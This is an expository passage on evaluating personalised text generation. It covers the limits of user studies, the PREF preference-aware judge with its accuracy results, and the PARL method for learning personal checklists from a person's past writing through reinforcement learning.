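User studies have weaknesses too. People have to predict how useful a report will be, and some benefits appear only later. One participant avoided complex actions until they trusted the system with simple ones, so their choices partly reflected what they expected of the system. Some participants trusted it too much. The reports highlighted the text that carried out each action, and when nothing was highlighted, these participants assumed the information didn't exist.

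The 73% satisfaction rate also doesn't show how much personalisation helped, because these participants didn't compare the reports with general ones. In an early study, all five participants preferred their personalised reports to general ones, but they liked personalised and general actions about equally often.

### When the judge knows the preference

Automatic judges do better when someone has written down what the user wants. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step judge.

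1. A language model lists what any good answer to the question should contain, without considering the user.
2. It reorders the list to suit the user's stated preferences, and adds anything missing.
3. It scores each answer against the revised list.

For a summary of the company article, the first list might include the layoffs, the profits, the recall and factual accuracy. If the employee had said she worried about her job, the second step would move the layoffs to the top. Accuracy would stay on the list, because the design requires even a summary that suits the user to be factually correct.

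Fu and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions, each with a stated preference and four possible answers, only one of which was suitable. In one example, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. The table shows how often three language models identified the right answer. The figures for the first two methods come from the earlier paper that introduced the questions.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
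|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 27% | 37% | 34% |
| A one-sentence reminder of the preference | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| PREF | 92% | 97% | 92% |

Most of the improvement came from the reminder. PREF added another 4 to 8 percentage points, and a developer or the user can read and correct the list. The personal reordering helped the smallest model most and made almost no difference to the accuracy of Llama 3 70B.

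Fu and colleagues also tested whether the judge gave weight to the right things. The questions came with explanations of why the correct answer suited the user, and the researchers had the model order the list by importance twice, once using the preference and once using the explanation. The two orderings had a correlation of 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.47 for Llama 3 70B. So the judge could usually find the right answer even when its ordering from the preference matched the one from the explanation only moderately.

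These results are compatible with the interviews because a dislike of fish is enough to decide which dish to recommend, while many different reports could fit a profile of someone's research. Personalized RewardBench showed a similar contrast. The model's choices were near-perfect when it had the person's list of wishes and much worse when it didn't. Fu and colleagues tested only answers to questions, and they note that long summaries may need a more detailed list.

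### Learning a checklist from what a person has written

Qiu and colleagues tried to learn a personal checklist without asking the person for preferences. Their method, PARL, uses texts the person has written to generate criteria, such as habits of style or structure, and keeps only those that the person's past texts consistently meet.

A consistent criterion is still useless if almost any competent text would meet it. PARL therefore uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the checklists. The model gets a high reward if a real text by the person scores higher on the checklist than imitations written by language models. For each imitation, the method multiplies the difference between the two scores by a constant, κ, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, then multiplies the results for all the imitations together. With κ at 10, a real text that scores 0.9 against imitations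 at 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. A checklist that every text passes gives 0.5 for each imitation, or 0.25 here, so training favours criteria that distinguish the person's writing from imitations. One version of the reward also takes into account how well the real text scores.

Qiu and colleagues tested this version on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table shows how often a text met every item on the person's checklist.

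| Text | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the person | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| General model, no personalisation | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The checklists easily separated the person's writing from a general model's. The gap to the best imitation was much smaller, but a model trained for the task wrote that imitation, so it may have been close to the person's style. Without the training, checklists from the same 8-billion-parameter model did not separate the two at all. For Reddit posts and headlines, the best imitation even passed slightly more often than the real text. When the researchers trained the method without comparing real texts with imitations, nearly every text passed in most cases.

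Another approach is to give a much larger language model the person's past texts and ask it for a single score. When tested, this worked reasonably well for reviews, but the model rated some general Reddit posts above the person's own, and its scores showed no clear pattern for headlines. These results support learning specific criteria instead of asking for one overall judgement.

PARL's main limitation for summaries is that it learns from what people write rather than what they like to read. An employee who writes blunt two-line messages may still want a full account of the layoffs. The PENS headlines are closer to what a summariser needs.

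The method also treats the person's own text as the best possible answer. Balepur and colleagues criticise this assumption in other work, because a language model might write something the user prefers. In the 2020 OpenAI experiment, labellers often preferred the trained summariser's version to the original poster's. A checklist trained to always prefer the human version would count such an improvement as a failure.
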